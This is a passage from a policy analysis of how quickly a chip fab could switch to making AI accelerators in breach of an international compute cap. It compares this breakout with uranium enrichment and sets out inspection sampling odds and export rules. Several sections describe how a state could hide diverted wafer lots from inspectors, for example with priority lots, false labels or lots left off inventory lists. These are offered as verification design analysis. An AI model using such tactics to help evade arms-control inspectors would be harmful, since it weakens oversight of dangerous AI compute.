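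For a new design, 17 months is closer to a minimum than a forecast, because it allows a year for design and five months for production but no time to correct faults. Rubin's schedule gives an idea of how long a company takes after tapeout. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's next-gen Rubin GPU, Vera CPU rumors* reported plans for a tapeout in June 2025, samples in September and mass production in early 2026. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia Rubin architecture taped out with six chips at TSMC* quotes Huang as confirming the tapeout, though not the month. According to a report relayed by TrendForce, volume production began in early 2026, and mass shipments would start in the third quarter at the earliest.

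If the June date is right, Rubin needed at least 13 months from tapeout to mass shipments. The planned three months to the first samples roughly match the calculated time for priority wafers, and the gap between volume production and mass shipments is about as long as production normally takes. Most of the extra time came between the samples and volume production, when engineers test a chip and raise its yield. A state in a hurry could shorten that period by accepting worse chips. Its first 100,000 accelerators of a new design would therefore probably take between 17 months and a little over two years.

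### Delay and throughput

Chips and uranium differ most clearly when the quantity or the capacity changes. The next table compares Iran Watch's plant, starting with uranium enriched to 5 percent, with the example fab, starting with masks and HBM in stock.

| | Enrichment plant with 3,132 centrifuges | Fab starting 30,000 wafers a month |
|---|---:|---:|
| Delay before the first output | Up to 4 days | 5–6 months |
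| Further time for a basic amount | 30 days for one weapon | 6 days for 100,000 accelerators |
| Further time for ten times as much | 305 days | 56 days |
| Saving from twice the capacity, for the basic amount | 15 days | 3 days |

Capacity affects breakout time much more in enrichment than in chipmaking. Cutting the plant to 1,044 centrifuges raises the time for five weapons from 153 days to 473, according to Iran Watch's figures. A fab with a third of the capacity would take only 11 days longer to supply 100,000 accelerators.

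Multiplying the delay before the first unit by the output rate gives the quantity for which the delay and the production after it take equally long. For the example fab, that is about three million accelerators, so for any smaller number, most of the total time is the wait for the first one. For the enrichment plant, a four-day delay corresponds to about 157 SWU, an eighth of the work for one weapon from 5 percent uranium, so enrichment takes most of the time. Starting from 60 percent uranium, however, a weapon needs only 112 SWU, so settling can take longer than the enrichment itself.

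The contrast assumes that the enrichment plant's operator doesn't re-pipe its cascades and that HBM isn't scarce. Re-piping would give the plant a long delay too; Glaser thought it might take several months. When HBM is scarce, a chip line behaves more like an enrichment plant. With memory for 25,000 accelerators a month, a state that wanted a million would have to wait more than three years, and doubling its HBM supply would almost halve that time.

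### What carries over from lawful production

The more reactor fuel a state stores, the closer it is to a weapon. At the larger plant that Iran Watch considers, making the fuel for one weapon takes 99 days from natural uranium but 30 from uranium enriched to 5 percent. Phone processors give a fab no such head start, because its first accelerator wafer would still have to start from bare silicon, even after ten years of making phone chips.

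Lawful production of phone chips keeps the fab line ready. The machines are running, the engineers have practice, and the process already has a good yield, so the state avoids the years it would take to build and tune a new fab. This is more like having trained operators and working centrifuges than having a stock of enriched uranium.

Tested accelerator dies and weakened accelerators are the closest counterparts to enriched uranium. Like uranium enriched to 60 percent, they have already gone through almost all of their processing. An agreement that limits only finished, full-strength accelerators would therefore allow the equivalent of a large stock of uranium just below weapons grade.

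An enrichment plant produces its material steadily, so halfway through a breakout it has roughly half of what it needs. The fab, by contrast, delivers no accelerators for the first five months, so a lack of finished chips in the fourth month isn't evidence that the breakout is going badly. If HBM and packaging can keep up, the fab then delivers more than half a million accelerators a month, reaching a total of about 3.5 million by the end of the first year, or about a sixth of the world's present stock.

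### What remains to be done afterwards

Neither breakout time includes the last steps. A state with weapons-grade uranium still has to build the weapon, and according to Iran Watch, it could make the parts other than the core on a laboratory scale, which would be difficult to detect. The amount of uranium needed depends on the weapon's design. Iran Watch assumes 16 kg of metal in each core but cites experts who think 7 kg could be enough for a weaker weapon. Enriching that smaller amount would take less than half the time.

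A state with 100,000 accelerators needs servers, networks, electricity and cooling. That many Rubins would fill about 1,400 racks and need 50,000 Vera processors and 50,000 switches, which also have to come from a fab. Final assembly is quick by comparison. According to Chu and colleagues, Huang said that a tray of Rubin accelerators takes five minutes to assemble, down from two hours for the previous generation. Electricity is a bigger obstacle. At up to 2,300 watts each, the accelerators alone could draw 230 megawatts.

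A state could build the data centre while its wafers were in the fab, or make room in an existing one by removing older chips. It could also start using the first 10,000 accelerators before the rest arrived. Uranium is different because a state with only half the material for a bomb can't make one. So 25 kg of U-235 makes sense as a threshold for inspectors, while any threshold for chips, including 100,000, is partly arbitrary.

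### Where the analogy holds

The main published comparison with uranium concerns training, not chip production. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* likens an AI chip processing data to a centrifuge enriching uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. The analogy works well for speed. A training run needs a certain number of operations, just as a bomb needs a certain number of separative work units (SWU), and twice as many chips can do the work in about half the time. Breakout time in this sense therefore depends on how many chips a state has.

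The same work also says that the analogy has limits, some of which favour the chip inspector. By its count, each dual-use good that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas a few firms dominate advanced chips. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), building a chip supply chain in secret would be very difficult, whereas an enrichment plant can be small enough to hide. But uranium gives off radiation that helps inspectors identify and track it, and chips have no such natural signature.

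The comparison is less reliable when chips take the place of uranium, because a bomb uses up its uranium while an accelerator can train models for years. A figure in both that work and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* presents the two as equivalent inputs, which is reasonable as an argument for regulating chips. But a stock of chips is more like a stock of centrifuges, so counting it the way inspectors count uranium would understate what it can do over time.

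The comparison with uranium is most misleading when it is used to suggest that production capacity determines how soon a fab can break out, as Scher and colleagues do in the MIRI draft when they argue for a production limit. Capacity does determine breakout time for centrifuges, but halving a fab's capacity from 30,000 wafers a month to 15,000 would delay the first 100,000 accelerators by about six days. The draft's warning about the chips a fab could make over many years is better supported, because capacity mainly determines how many accelerators follow the first ones.

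## What would reveal a switch, and how early?

A fab that switches from phone processors to accelerators delivers no accelerators for about five months, so finished chips are one of the last signs of a switch. Mask makers, memory suppliers and the fab's own staff could notice the change much earlier, if they know what to look for and can tell someone outside.

### Signs along the production path

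The table counts back from the first finished accelerators. The times are calculated from normal stage times for an N5 chip, assuming each supplier starts as late as it can.

| Sign | Who could see it first | Weeks before the first accelerators |
|---|---|---:|
| Engineers begin a new design | Design staff, sellers of design software | 74 or more |
| An order for extra packaging machines | Equipment makers | 38–47 or more |
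| DRAM wafers started for HBM | The memory maker | 29–34 |
| Tapeout file and mask order | The mask shop | 23–27 |
| Masks enter the fab and the first wafers start | Fab staff, resident inspectors | 22–25 |
| Finished wafers leave the fab | Fab staff, the test company | 9–12 |
| HBM, interposers and substrates reach the packaging plant | Their suppliers, packaging staff | About 8 |
| Accelerators arrive at a data centre | Server makers, grid operators, satellites | None |

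If the fab prioritizes the accelerator wafers, the first wafer start comes only 13 to 18 weeks before the first chips. A state that already has a design, masks or HBM in storage may show none of the signs in the first four rows.

The tapeout file contains the whole chip design, so an engineer who opened it could find thousands of identical arithmetic units and the circuits that connect to HBM. Even without the file, the number of dies on each mask is a clue. A scanner prints a field of at most 26 by 33 mm, which fits one 800 mm² accelerator die or about eight 100 mm² phone processors. A designer could reduce this difference by splitting the accelerator into several small dies.

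The fab's control software records which masks and settings each lot uses, so an inspector with access could see a new product on the day its first lot starts. But the state's engineers run that software and could enter accelerators under a phone processor's name. An inspector would need to check the record against other evidence, such as the scanner's log of the masks it loaded, or the wafers themselves. The grid of dies is visible after the first few layers, and about 63 large accelerator dies look very different from several hundred small phone processor dies. Electricity bills and chemical deliveries would be little help, because both products use the same machines and materials.

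A shortage of phone processors would be a weak sign of a switch. The 5,570 wafers needed for 100,000 accelerators could instead make about 3.3 million phone processors, roughly a fifth of one month's output from the example fab. The fab would also keep delivering phone processors for three months from wafers started before the switch, and its customers could then draw on their stocks.

HBM and packaging are more revealing. Each accelerator the size of a B200 needs eight HBM stacks, so 100,000 accelerators need 800,000 stacks. A phone-chip fab has no use for these stacks, and three companies make almost all of them. A packaging plant working for the state would also need more test machines, since accelerators take far longer to test than phone processors.

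Data centres are a poor place to look first. A site for 100,000 accelerators could need more than 200 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but the state could spread the chips over many smaller sites or put them in a building that inspectors already know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because advances in distributed training will let many data centres work as one.

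### Open breakout

In an open breakout, the state announces its withdrawal or expels the inspectors, so other governments know at once. If the state has masks and HBM in storage, they have nearly the full five to six months of warning. If it has a bank of tested dies, they have about two months. If it has been making weakened versions of a full-strength die, they may have only days.

Expelling inspectors doesn't prove that a breakout has begun. Iran has shut inspectors out of its bombed plants, for example, but no one outside knows whether it is enriching uranium. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an agreement could treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself, or presume that it conceals one, as nuclear inspectors do. Other governments could then respond without first having to prove what is happening inside the fab.

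If inspectors examined every lot in the line on their last visit and found no accelerators, none can leave the fab for about 90 days after that visit at a normal pace, or 30 if the state rushes production. Testing and packaging then take another 9 to 12 weeks unless the state can shorten them. The last visit to an enrichment plant gives much less assurance, because a cascade can settle into a new output within a day or two.

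### Diverting a few lots in secret

A state that wants to hide its accelerators could mix a few lots into a fab's normal production. The example fab starts 30,000 wafers a month, or 1,200 lots of 25. Diverting 2 percent of the lots would give the state 24 a month, enough for about 10,800 accelerators. It would start enough wafers for 100,000 accelerators in about nine months and have the last of the chips after 14 or 15 months.

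Suppose inspectors pick lots at random and can recognise an accelerator whenever they see one. If p is the diverted share and n is the number of lots they check, then:

chance of catching at least one = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 2 percent of lots are diverted and 100 are checked, this chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. The table gives the chance for other values.

| Share of lots diverted | 50 lots checked | 100 lots checked | 300 lots checked |
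|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% | 78% |
| 1% | 39% | 63% | 95% |
| 2% | 64% | 87% | 99.8% |
| 5% | 92% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

The size of the fab hardly affects these figures. Checking 100 lots is about as effective in a line of 3,600 lots as in one of 36,000, so inspectors don't need to examine a fixed fraction of production.

Repeated inspections quickly raise the odds of catching a switch. Suppose inspectors check 100 lots from the line at the end of each month. In a fab with a 90-day cycle time, diverted lots make up about 0.7 percent of the wafers after one month, so that inspection has a 49 percent chance of finding one. The chance rises to 74 percent at the second inspection and 87 percent at the third. The chance that all three miss the diversion is less than 2 percent, and at the third inspection the first accelerators are still two or three months away.

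A state that diverted fewer lots would get very few chips. To keep the risk of being caught at each inspection below 10 percent, it could divert only about 0.1 percent of its lots, or 32 wafers a month. At that rate, it would need almost 15 years to start enough wafers for 100,000 accelerators, and inspectors would very probably catch it long before then.

However, a state whose secret diversion is discovered early can speed up the rest of it. If inspectors expose the diversion after three months, the state has already started wafers for about 32,000 accelerators. It can then abandon secrecy, start the wafers for the other 68,000 in four days, and have all 100,000 five to six months later. The secret plan would have needed almost another year, but the warning is only as long as an open breakout would take from discovery.

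American export rules already use outside testing for finished chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which governs Nvidia's H200 sales to China, requires an independent laboratory to test the chips' performance. The laboratory can test a representative sample of each batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. That works for chips that a company submits for export, but inspectors in a fab would be looking for chips the owner wants to hide.

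### Where the sampling arithmetic fails

The 87 percent depends on inspectors choosing at random from all the lots. If they choose from a list the fab provides, and the fab leaves the diverted lots off it, they will never find one however many they check. To catch this, they would have to count the boxes in the building themselves and compare the total with the list. Advance notice of a visit causes a similar problem because it gives the fab time to move boxes to another building.

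Inspectors may also fail to recognise an accelerator lot when they check one. If they recognise it only half the time, perhaps because many wafers have just their first few layers, the chance of finding at least one in 100 checks falls from 87 percent to 63 percent. Small dies and false labels would lower it further.

The state also makes diverted lots harder to find by giving them priority. Lots that pass through the fab in 30 to 45 days, instead of 90, make up only 0.7 to 1 percent of the wafers in the line at any moment, so the chance of finding one in 100 checks is 49 to 63 percent. Inspectors who visited less than once a month could miss some of these lots.

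The most serious problem is that a cap permits some accelerators. Suppose 10 percent of the lots are lawful accelerators and the state adds another 2 percent. A sample of 100 lots would contain 12 accelerator lots on average instead of 10, but chance alone often shifts the count by three either way. Inspectors would have to match each accelerator lot to a declared order and follow it until the finished chips count against the quota. Even this tracking isn't enough if the state makes lawful weakened chips from full-strength dies, because the lots are identical until the maker applies the limit.

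Checks on memory and packaging can cover some of these gaps. Diverting 10,800 accelerators a month takes only 2 percent of the fab's wafers but about 86,000 HBM stacks. If the state's lawful supply is enough for 25,000 accelerators a month, the diversion raises its demand for HBM by more than 40 percent. An inspector would find it much easier to compare HBM deliveries with the number of declared accelerators than to look for 24 lots among 1,200. But the comparison would not reveal the diversion if the state had a secret stockpile of HBM.

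### A hidden second fab

A state could avoid inspectors by secretly building another fab. Wei's 2026 figures for TSMC are two to three years for construction and one to two years to ramp up production, so a secret fab would need three to five years to reach full output. If others discovered it only when the building was complete, they would still have at least five or six months before it produced its first accelerators, because the wafers have to go through every manufacturing step.

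Koopmanschap and Barten judge a hidden fab infeasible partly because of its size. But a fab that needs to make only 100,000 accelerators could be much smaller than TSMC's. By SemiAnalysis's figures, ten EUV scanners can handle 15,000 N3 wafers a month, or 1,500 each. N5 needs fewer EUV exposures, so one scanner could handle perhaps 2,500 N5 wafers a month and expose all 5,570 in about ten weeks.

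Such a line would still need every other kind of machine that N5 uses, along with people who can tune the process, and it would stop whenever its only scanner broke down. ASML is the only maker of EUV scanners and knows where it installs them, so a missing scanner would be a strong sign of such a line years in advance. The state might find it easier to build a second phone-chip fab openly, which the cap allows, and switch it later. Inspectors would then know about the fab from the start, but would again have to find the diverted lots.

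### How long detection has taken in practice

Two cases from China show how late outsiders can learn what a fab has made. In July 2022 TechInsights reported that SMIC had made a Bitcoin-mining chip on a seven-nanometre process. Few outsiders had expected SMIC to manage this without EUV scanners. The chip had been on sale since July 2021, so the report came a year after the first sales and probably at least 15 months after the first wafers. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many of these chips SMIC had made by then.

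In October 2024 TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's accelerators, and found a die made by TSMC, which American rules barred from supplying Huawei. The die matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, which denied doing business with Huawei.

The exact delay is unknown because public accounts don't establish when the first of these wafers entered the fab. It was probably at least five months, the normal time to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator, and the quantities suggest it was longer. Estimates range from more than 2 million dies to more than 2.9 million. At 36 good dies per wafer, the higher figure would mean about 80,000 wafers, or 3,200 full lots.

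Sampling more lots would not have exposed the Sophgo order. TSMC ran the fab and had the die layout, so it could have examined every wafer. To catch the order, TSMC needed to know that the design belonged to Huawei and would go into an accelerator. An inspector who checks a fab's output only against its declared orders could miss a similar order if the customer's declaration is false.

In both cases, TechInsights could obtain a finished product. A government that makes accelerators for its own data centres need not sell any, so outsiders might never get one to take apart. Discovering a secret military programme could therefore take longer than the year or so it took in these cases. The two cases also don't show what resident inspectors could do, because neither fab had any.

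### The American rule of November 2026

The United States responded to the Sophgo case by changing what a fab must assume about its customers. The new rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), took effect on 16 January 2025. It was issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* describes the diversion to Huawei as demonstrating the weakness that the rule addressed.

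WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* (2025) explains that fabs had found it hard to tell which export category their customers' chips belonged in. The 2025 rule required them to presume that an advanced logic chip was a controlled data-centre chip unless they could show otherwise. A notice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) lists three ways to overcome the presumption, which involved an approved designer, an approved packaging company, or an authorised designer whose chip met set criteria.

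One of the tests uses features that a packaging company can check. To pass, the law firm ArentFox Schiff reports, the finished package must contain no HBM and have fewer than 35 billion transistors if the company exports it in 2027, or fewer than 40 billion from 2029. The count covers the whole package, so a designer can't pass by splitting one large die into several small ones. Nvidia's H100 accelerator has 80 billion transistors, well above both limits, and Apple's A16 phone processor has about 16 billion, well below them.

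The rule of 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrows these exceptions. It deals mostly with foreign data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, but its third main change concerns fabs and packaging companies. That change leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where the United States requires a licence for AI chips. China is one of these places, and the rule adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the remaining exceptions depend on where the designer is located or where its ultimate parent company is headquartered.

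Some news coverage describes the change more broadly than the official summary does. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, writes that fabs can no longer assume a design's performance from the specifications their customer provides, but the official summary doesn't apply that to every customer. Fabs also didn't always depend on those specifications. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), a Reuters report, says that TSMC could previously check the computing power of certain Chinese designs itself, but can no longer use that check to avoid a licence for the affected customers.

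TSMC acted quickly, and by 20 November it had ordered a halt to affected work at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a licence, two people told Reuters. It would generally limit those customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without HBM or advanced packaging. It also required closer checks on customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, including orders placed through subsidiaries abroad. Another source said some Chinese designers of AI chips were still using TSMC's seven-nanometre process until the rule took effect, two years after the Sophgo case.

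A presumption's main advantage for detection is that it can apply as soon as a fab accepts an order, because the fab already knows the customer and the process node. That is about half a year before the first accelerator exists, whereas TechInsights needed a finished product. However, the presumption also covers harmless chips, and Morales reports that it threatens supplies for phones, televisions and cars.

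The rule relies on the fab having something to lose by breaking American law. TSMC, a private company outside China, has reason to refuse a suspicious Chinese order. In a breakout, the government that places the order may also control the fab, so foreign inspectors would have to make the checks that TSMC now makes itself.

### What inspectors could use now

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify an AI agreement, but few concern the inside of a fab. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes starting by locating existing chips through declarations and inspections, and by monitoring fabs so that new chips enter the records as they are made. Cameras or features built into the chips would then help inspectors keep track of them. According to the paper, inspections of data centres could begin immediately if governments allowed access, but most of its other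 methods would need years of research. It lists tracking the chip supply chain among the tasks that governments should start early.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. The technical layers use security features in AI chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure quantities such as power use. All three monitor chips at work in a data centre. They could show that a known accelerator is training a forbidden model, but they wouldn't reveal that a fab had made an extra accelerator and sent it elsewhere.

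The layers based on people apply to a fab more directly, and Baker and colleagues consider them the closest to ready. The table compares them with the factory inspections that Barnett and colleagues assessed.

| Method | What it could reveal about a fab | Readiness and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower programmes | False orders, hidden lots, secret designs | Ready to use; depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
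| Interviews with staff | Accounts that conflict with each other or with the records | Simple, with precedents; depends on how well staff can lie |
| National intelligence | Equipment purchases, construction, government plans | In use for other treaties; hard for third parties to verify |
| Checks on a working fab's output or designs | Chips above the quota or without authorisation | Needs significant further work |
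| Checks that a fab has shut down | Any production at all | No technical hurdle |

People who work on the chips could also provide the earliest warning. The designers of a new accelerator would know about it more than a year before the first chip, and a covert programme would need help from the mask shop, the fab, the memory supplier and the packaging plant. But many of these people need not know that their work is forbidden. A government can tell only a small group where the chips are really going, so an engineer who processes a lot labelled as a lawful accelerator has nothing to report.

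Baker and colleagues also warn that verification can expose trade secrets and concentrate power. A tapeout file is among a chip company's most valuable secrets, and a fab's control system holds such secrets for all its customers. A government could therefore have an honest reason to refuse inspectors the two records that would reveal a switch earliest. Counting boxes and looking at the dies on a wafer would disclose less, and inspectors could do both with existing equipment. Neither Baker and colleagues' summary nor the summary of *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* reports a trial of such checks in a working fab, so any estimate of how likely an inspector would be to recognise a diverted lot is still an assumption.

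## Would the warning be long enough, and which rules would lengthen it?

If a state has stored masks and HBM, an open breakout gives other governments five to six months of warning. That is enough for responses they have prepared in advance, such as stopping HBM shipments, but probably not for ones they still have to negotiate. Removing spare HBM and packaging capacity would add the most time, with little effect on phone and PC chips.

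### What warning is for

The American strategist Fred Iklé argued that detection alone does not deter cheating. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960) examined what happens when a state expects to gain more from a violation than it loses by being caught. Iklé developed the argument in a 1961 article, "After Detection – What?". In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) quotes his warning that a state may believe it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

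Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. He thought sanctions would be hard to sustain, since the injured country might care more about other policies. He also doubted that other states could deter cheating by only restoring the earlier military balance, because a cheat who expected that response would lose nothing if caught and would gain if not.

For chips, restoring the balance would mean making as many accelerators as the cheat. Suppose a state secretly diverts enough wafers to make 10,800 accelerators a month, and a rival with an identical fab finds out after three months. If both then produce at full speed, the cheat keeps a lead of about 32,000 accelerators. The lead stops growing, but neither state is keeping to the cap any more, and states without a fab can't respond this way.

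The nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules* (1976) that countries could lawfully come within hours of having a bomb by storing plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Inspectors could account for every gram and still give no useful warning. Wohlstetter considered a warning timely only if it left other governments time to act. He noted that American planners in 1946 had hoped for two to three years of warning, partly because they wrongly believed they could make plutonium unusable in weapons.

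By Wohlstetter's standard, full-strength accelerators sold as weaker chips are the most dangerous stock a state could lawfully hold, because it might restore them within days. A die bank leaves about two months of warning.

### How quickly other states could stop a fab

The clearest example of a sudden cut-off is Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory maker that the United States accused of stealing technology. *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd to the Entity List* (US Department of Commerce, 2018) restricted exports to the company from 30 October 2018. According to *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China's Tech Ambitions* (Caixin Global, 2018), staff from Applied Materials, an American toolmaker, left on the day of the announcement, and ASML's staff left within days.

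After the US ban, work on Fujian Jinhua's second production line stopped, but the first line kept running. Silicon UK's *Chinese Chip Giant Fujian Jinhua To Cease DRAM Production After US Ban* relayed a report that production would end by March 2019, four to five months after the ban, as imported materials ran out. Jinhua was still a pilot plant and was losing engineers from its Taiwanese partner, so an established fab could probably last longer.

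Stopping a fab after four months would be too late to prevent a first batch of accelerators. At a normal pace, a wafer spends three months in the fab, so by then the fab would have finished every wafer it started in the first month. The table applies this to the example fab, assuming it runs at its full rate of 30,000 wafers a month until it stops.

| Fab stops after | Accelerator wafers finished | Accelerators they could supply |
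|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 months | 0 | 0 |
| 4 months | 30,000 | 540,000 |
| 5 months | 60,000 | 1.1 million |
| 12 months | 270,000 | 4.9 million |

To prevent the first 100,000 accelerators, other states would have to stop the fab within about three months, or within five to seven weeks if the fab puts accelerator wafers first in every queue. After that, they could still try to block packaging or the supply of HBM.

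ASML may be able to stop its EUV scanners immediately. South China Morning Post's *TSMC and ASML can remotely disable chip-making equipment* relays a 2024 Bloomberg report that the two companies could disable the most advanced machines if China invaded Taiwan. The Bangkok Post's version says ASML can force a shut-off remotely. But wafers past their last EUV layer could still continue through the fab, and a state might disconnect the scanners before breaking the agreement.

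Cutting off one material can have little effect on chip production. War in the Middle East stopped roughly a third of the world's helium supply in 2026, but chipmakers kept producing because they had stocks and long-term contracts and could outbid most other users, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*. Tom's Hardware reports that chipmakers store about six weeks' supply, while Samsung and SK hynix said they could withstand several months of disruption, according to The Star's *Middle East tensions rattle chip supply chains, raise gas risks* (2026).

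TSMC also recycles 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider*. If a six-week stock is measured against total use, that much recycling would make it last 30 to 60 weeks. Other countries kept selling helium throughout the 2026 shortage, but they might not do so in a breakout.

An HBM embargo would work faster against a state that makes no HBM. Suppliers could stop deliveries on the first day, and the state could then finish only as many HBM-based accelerators as its stockpile allowed.

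### Why a joint response could take longer than the breakout

Most of these measures require several governments to act together, which can be slow. The MATCH Act, a bill now before the US Congress, would give allies 150 days to match American limits on selling and servicing chipmaking tools in China before the United States imposed its own rules on their companies. That grace period alone is about as long as a breakout from stored masks and HBM would take.

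Members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act in April. It had not become law by November, when the Dutch government called its reach beyond American borders unacceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). China provided nearly a third of ASML's revenue last year, and up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

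Governments would presumably move faster after a clear breach of an agreement than in a trade dispute. But Roberts points out that states often have little interest in punishing a violation that doesn't threaten them, and that American allies have repeatedly doubted American evidence. An agreement could reduce both problems by having international inspectors establish the facts and specifying in advance which supplies would stop.

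Scher and colleagues would begin with diplomacy and sanctions, and then let members of their proposed agreement use other means to disrupt a dangerous AI project. An attack could stop a fab in a day. It would also destroy a source of ordinary chips and could start a war, possibly a nuclear one, since both founding members have nuclear weapons.

### How long could a fab run without outside support?

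There seems to be no public test of how long an advanced fab can run alone. The answer depends on the fab's stocks of parts and materials, and on which of its suppliers are in the same country.

TSMC's fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan depend on foreign companies for much of what they use. Fortune (2023) quotes TSMC's then chairman, Mark Liu, as saying that an attack would make its factories "non-operable" because they need constant contact with suppliers in Europe, Japan and the United States. He did not say how many days that would take. Liu wanted to discourage an invasion, so he had a reason to stress this weakness.

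The United States is better placed. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA make many of the machines a fab needs, and the country is the world's largest helium producer, but it still relies on ASML for lithography. South Korea has two of the three main HBM makers, so an HBM embargo would hardly affect it. But it also needs foreign machines, and it got 64.7 percent of its helium imports from Qatar in 2025.

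China has had the most reason to prepare. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* cites experts who think China's advanced tools could become inoperable within a year if ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron stopped servicing them. But the article argues that fabs probably wouldn't halt suddenly, because most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the fabs directly, and Chinese companies can replace some parts. TrendForce adds that fabs may stockpile spare parts, though outsiders would struggle to replace the original makers' software and precision components.

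Lithography is China's weakest point, but ASML can't switch off EUV scanners there because it has never shipped any. The Next Web expects a ban on servicing older scanners to reduce capacity gradually. That would leave time to make a first batch of accelerators.

Other states can't threaten to withdraw support they have already withdrawn. American toolmakers are no longer allowed to service China's advanced fabs, and ASML's finance chief says further limits would make Chinese competitors develop their own tools faster. He has an interest in protecting ASML's sales, but if he is right, export controls imposed now would weaken the penalties available under a later agreement.

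### Rules that would add time

The next table gives the calculated effect of each rule on an open breakout, except for design registration, which mainly helps against a secret one. The gains can't be added together, because some of the work happens in parallel.

| Rule | Time gained | Cost to ordinary chips | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stored masks for capped designs | 1–2 weeks | Almost none | Secret copies, or masks in use for lawful accelerators |
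| No die banks | 3–4 months | None | Hidden dies, or dies supposedly waiting for packaging |
| Registration of every design before mask making | Perhaps 1–3 months of earlier detection | Delays and exposure of trade secrets | False declarations, or a mask shop that the state controls |
| No HBM stockpiles | About 2 months | None | Hidden or salvaged stacks, or accelerators that use GDDR |
| No spare packaging machines | 4–5 months | Little, if the rule covers only advanced packaging | Hidden machines, or designs that need only ordinary packaging |
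| No new lithography tools | 3 days for 100,000 accelerators, 8 weeks for two million | No room to expand production | Existing tools are enough for a breakout |
| Halt to all advanced production, with machines removed | 3–5 years | Loss of all new advanced phone, PC and server chips | Governments refuse it, or keep fabs ready to restart |

A ban on stored masks achieves little because a mask shop can replace them quickly. If the cap allows some accelerators, the state needs masks to make them. Inspectors could lock those masks away between production runs, but the state would still have the design.

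A ban on die banks has to allow for dies on their way to packaging. If a state is allowed to make 120,000 accelerators a year and needs ten weeks to turn finished wafers into shipped products, it will normally hold enough dies for about 23,000 of them. An agreement could treat a much larger stock as a breach. It should also count every full-strength die against the quota, even if the maker sells it as a weaker chip.

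Registration would help most against a state preparing a new accelerator in secret. Inspectors would learn of an undeclared design at the mask shop instead of finding its wafers one to three months into production. The rule would add no warning if the state diverted wafers to a design it had already registered. Because the rule covers every chip, designers of phone processors would also have to wait for approval, even when they need new masks to correct a fault.

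### Limiting memory and packaging

If a state has to order packaging machines after it breaks the agreement, its first extra accelerators take nine to eleven months instead of five to six. That is close to the one-year breakout time that negotiators sought for Iran in 2015. To secure this longer delay, the agreement must remove idle packaging machines as well as limit production.

The supply of HBM can set a longer time for a chosen number of accelerators. If the state has no stockpile, and packaging and testing take two months, the limit is:

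monthly HBM supply = accelerators wanted / (target time in months − 2)

To keep a state 12 months away from having 100,000 accelerators, an agreement could let it receive enough HBM for 10,000 a month. That would support only 120,000 a year, whereas Epoch AI's cost model uses a figure of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwells. If the threshold were a million accelerators, the agreement could allow ten times as much HBM. Either way, the limit must cover the machines in the state's own memory plants as well as its imports.

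Phone and PC makers might benefit, because each bit of HBM that a memory maker gives up could free capacity for about three bits of ordinary DRAM. The harm would fall on lawful users of AI, who would have fewer accelerators.

### Equipment, chips and a complete halt

In the MIRI draft, sales of AI chips between members have a presumption of approval. For sales of AI chip-making equipment, the Executive Council must consider whether the buyer might divert the equipment or withdraw from the agreement. Scher and colleagues are stricter about equipment because a factory can keep making chips for many years.

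That reasoning is strongest for HBM and packaging machines, because limiting them would delay a breakout without affecting most phone chips. Limits on lithography tools would hold back many more ordinary chips. By the earlier estimate, one EUV scanner can handle perhaps 2,500 N5 wafers a month, enough for about 45,000 accelerators or 1.5 million phone processors. Yet blocking a new scanner would hardly delay the first 100,000 accelerators from existing fabs.

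If monitoring proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning all new AI chips. A ban would make inspection easier because any accelerator wafer would be a violation. But inspectors would still have to watch the fabs that made phone processors, which could switch to accelerators as fast as before if the state had kept masks, HBM and packaging machines.

Barnett and colleagues describe a broader version, a moratorium on new AI computing power. They argue that rivals could easily verify it by checking only that no one was producing new cutting-edge chips. That is true if advanced fabs shut down completely, but not if they keep making phone processors. A shutdown would cost far more, and the years of delay in the table would not apply if the machines stayed in place.

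### What if the state already has accelerators?

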